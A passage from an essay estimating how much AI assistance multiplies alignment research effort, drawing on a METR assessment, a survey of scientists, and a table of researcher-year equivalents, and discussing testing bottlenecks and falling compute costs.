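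Progress has not sped up nearly that much. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

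If code were a fair measure of effort, 45 times the effort for twice the speed would imply

λ ≈ ln 2 / ln 45 ≈ 0.18

which happens to be close to the average in Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis. The match shouldn't persuade anyone. An AI model can write ten versions of a program where a person would have written one, and the number of lines says nothing about whether the experiment was worth running. Anthropic also had more staff and computing in 2026 than in 2024.

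Scientists in general report much smaller savings. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who can do 40 hours' work in 33 gets about 21% more done per hour. In technical AI safety, a gain of that size would equal about one year's growth in staff at the rate on McAleese's curve.

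These figures give very different estimates of how many old-style researcher-years 600 alignment researchers supply in a year if they use AI.

| How AI's contribution counts | Researcher-years from 600 people |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 600 |
| By hours saved, as scientists report them | 730 |
| By a doubling of progress, if λ is 1 | 1,200 |
| By a doubling of progress, if λ is 0.5 | 2,400 |
| By lines of code, as at Anthropic | 27,000 |

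The last row is implausible because it would mean that the field now does as much work every year as the highest estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* for the field's whole history. The middle rows are more reasonable, but they use a speed-up from research on making AI more capable. METR measured tasks with clear criteria for success. An AI model can try thousands of ways to raise a test score, because the score shows which ones worked. Alignment researchers often lack such a score, and a method that only appears to make a model safe can be worse than one that plainly fails.

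Testing hypotheses was already becoming the slow part of research in other sciences. About 41% of the scientists in the survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. Amdahl's reasoning about processors applies here too. If testing takes half the time in a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Counting the hours saved as extra researcher-years would therefore overstate how much faster the field moves.

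Copies of an AI model also lack the varied training and hunches that new human colleagues bring. They may favour the same few ideas, so λ could be lower for AI researchers than for human ones. It could also be higher, since copies need no training and can share results immediately. Trammell's proposed experiment, in which increasingly large groups of agents work on the same problem, would help settle this.

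Measuring effort in money avoids having to decide how many human researchers an AI model counts as, because a laboratory pays for the model's work through its computing bill. But the price of a given amount of AI work keeps falling. If it halves every year and a laboratory spends a steady $10 million a year, then after five years the laboratory is getting 32 times as much AI work, even though its spending hasn't grown.
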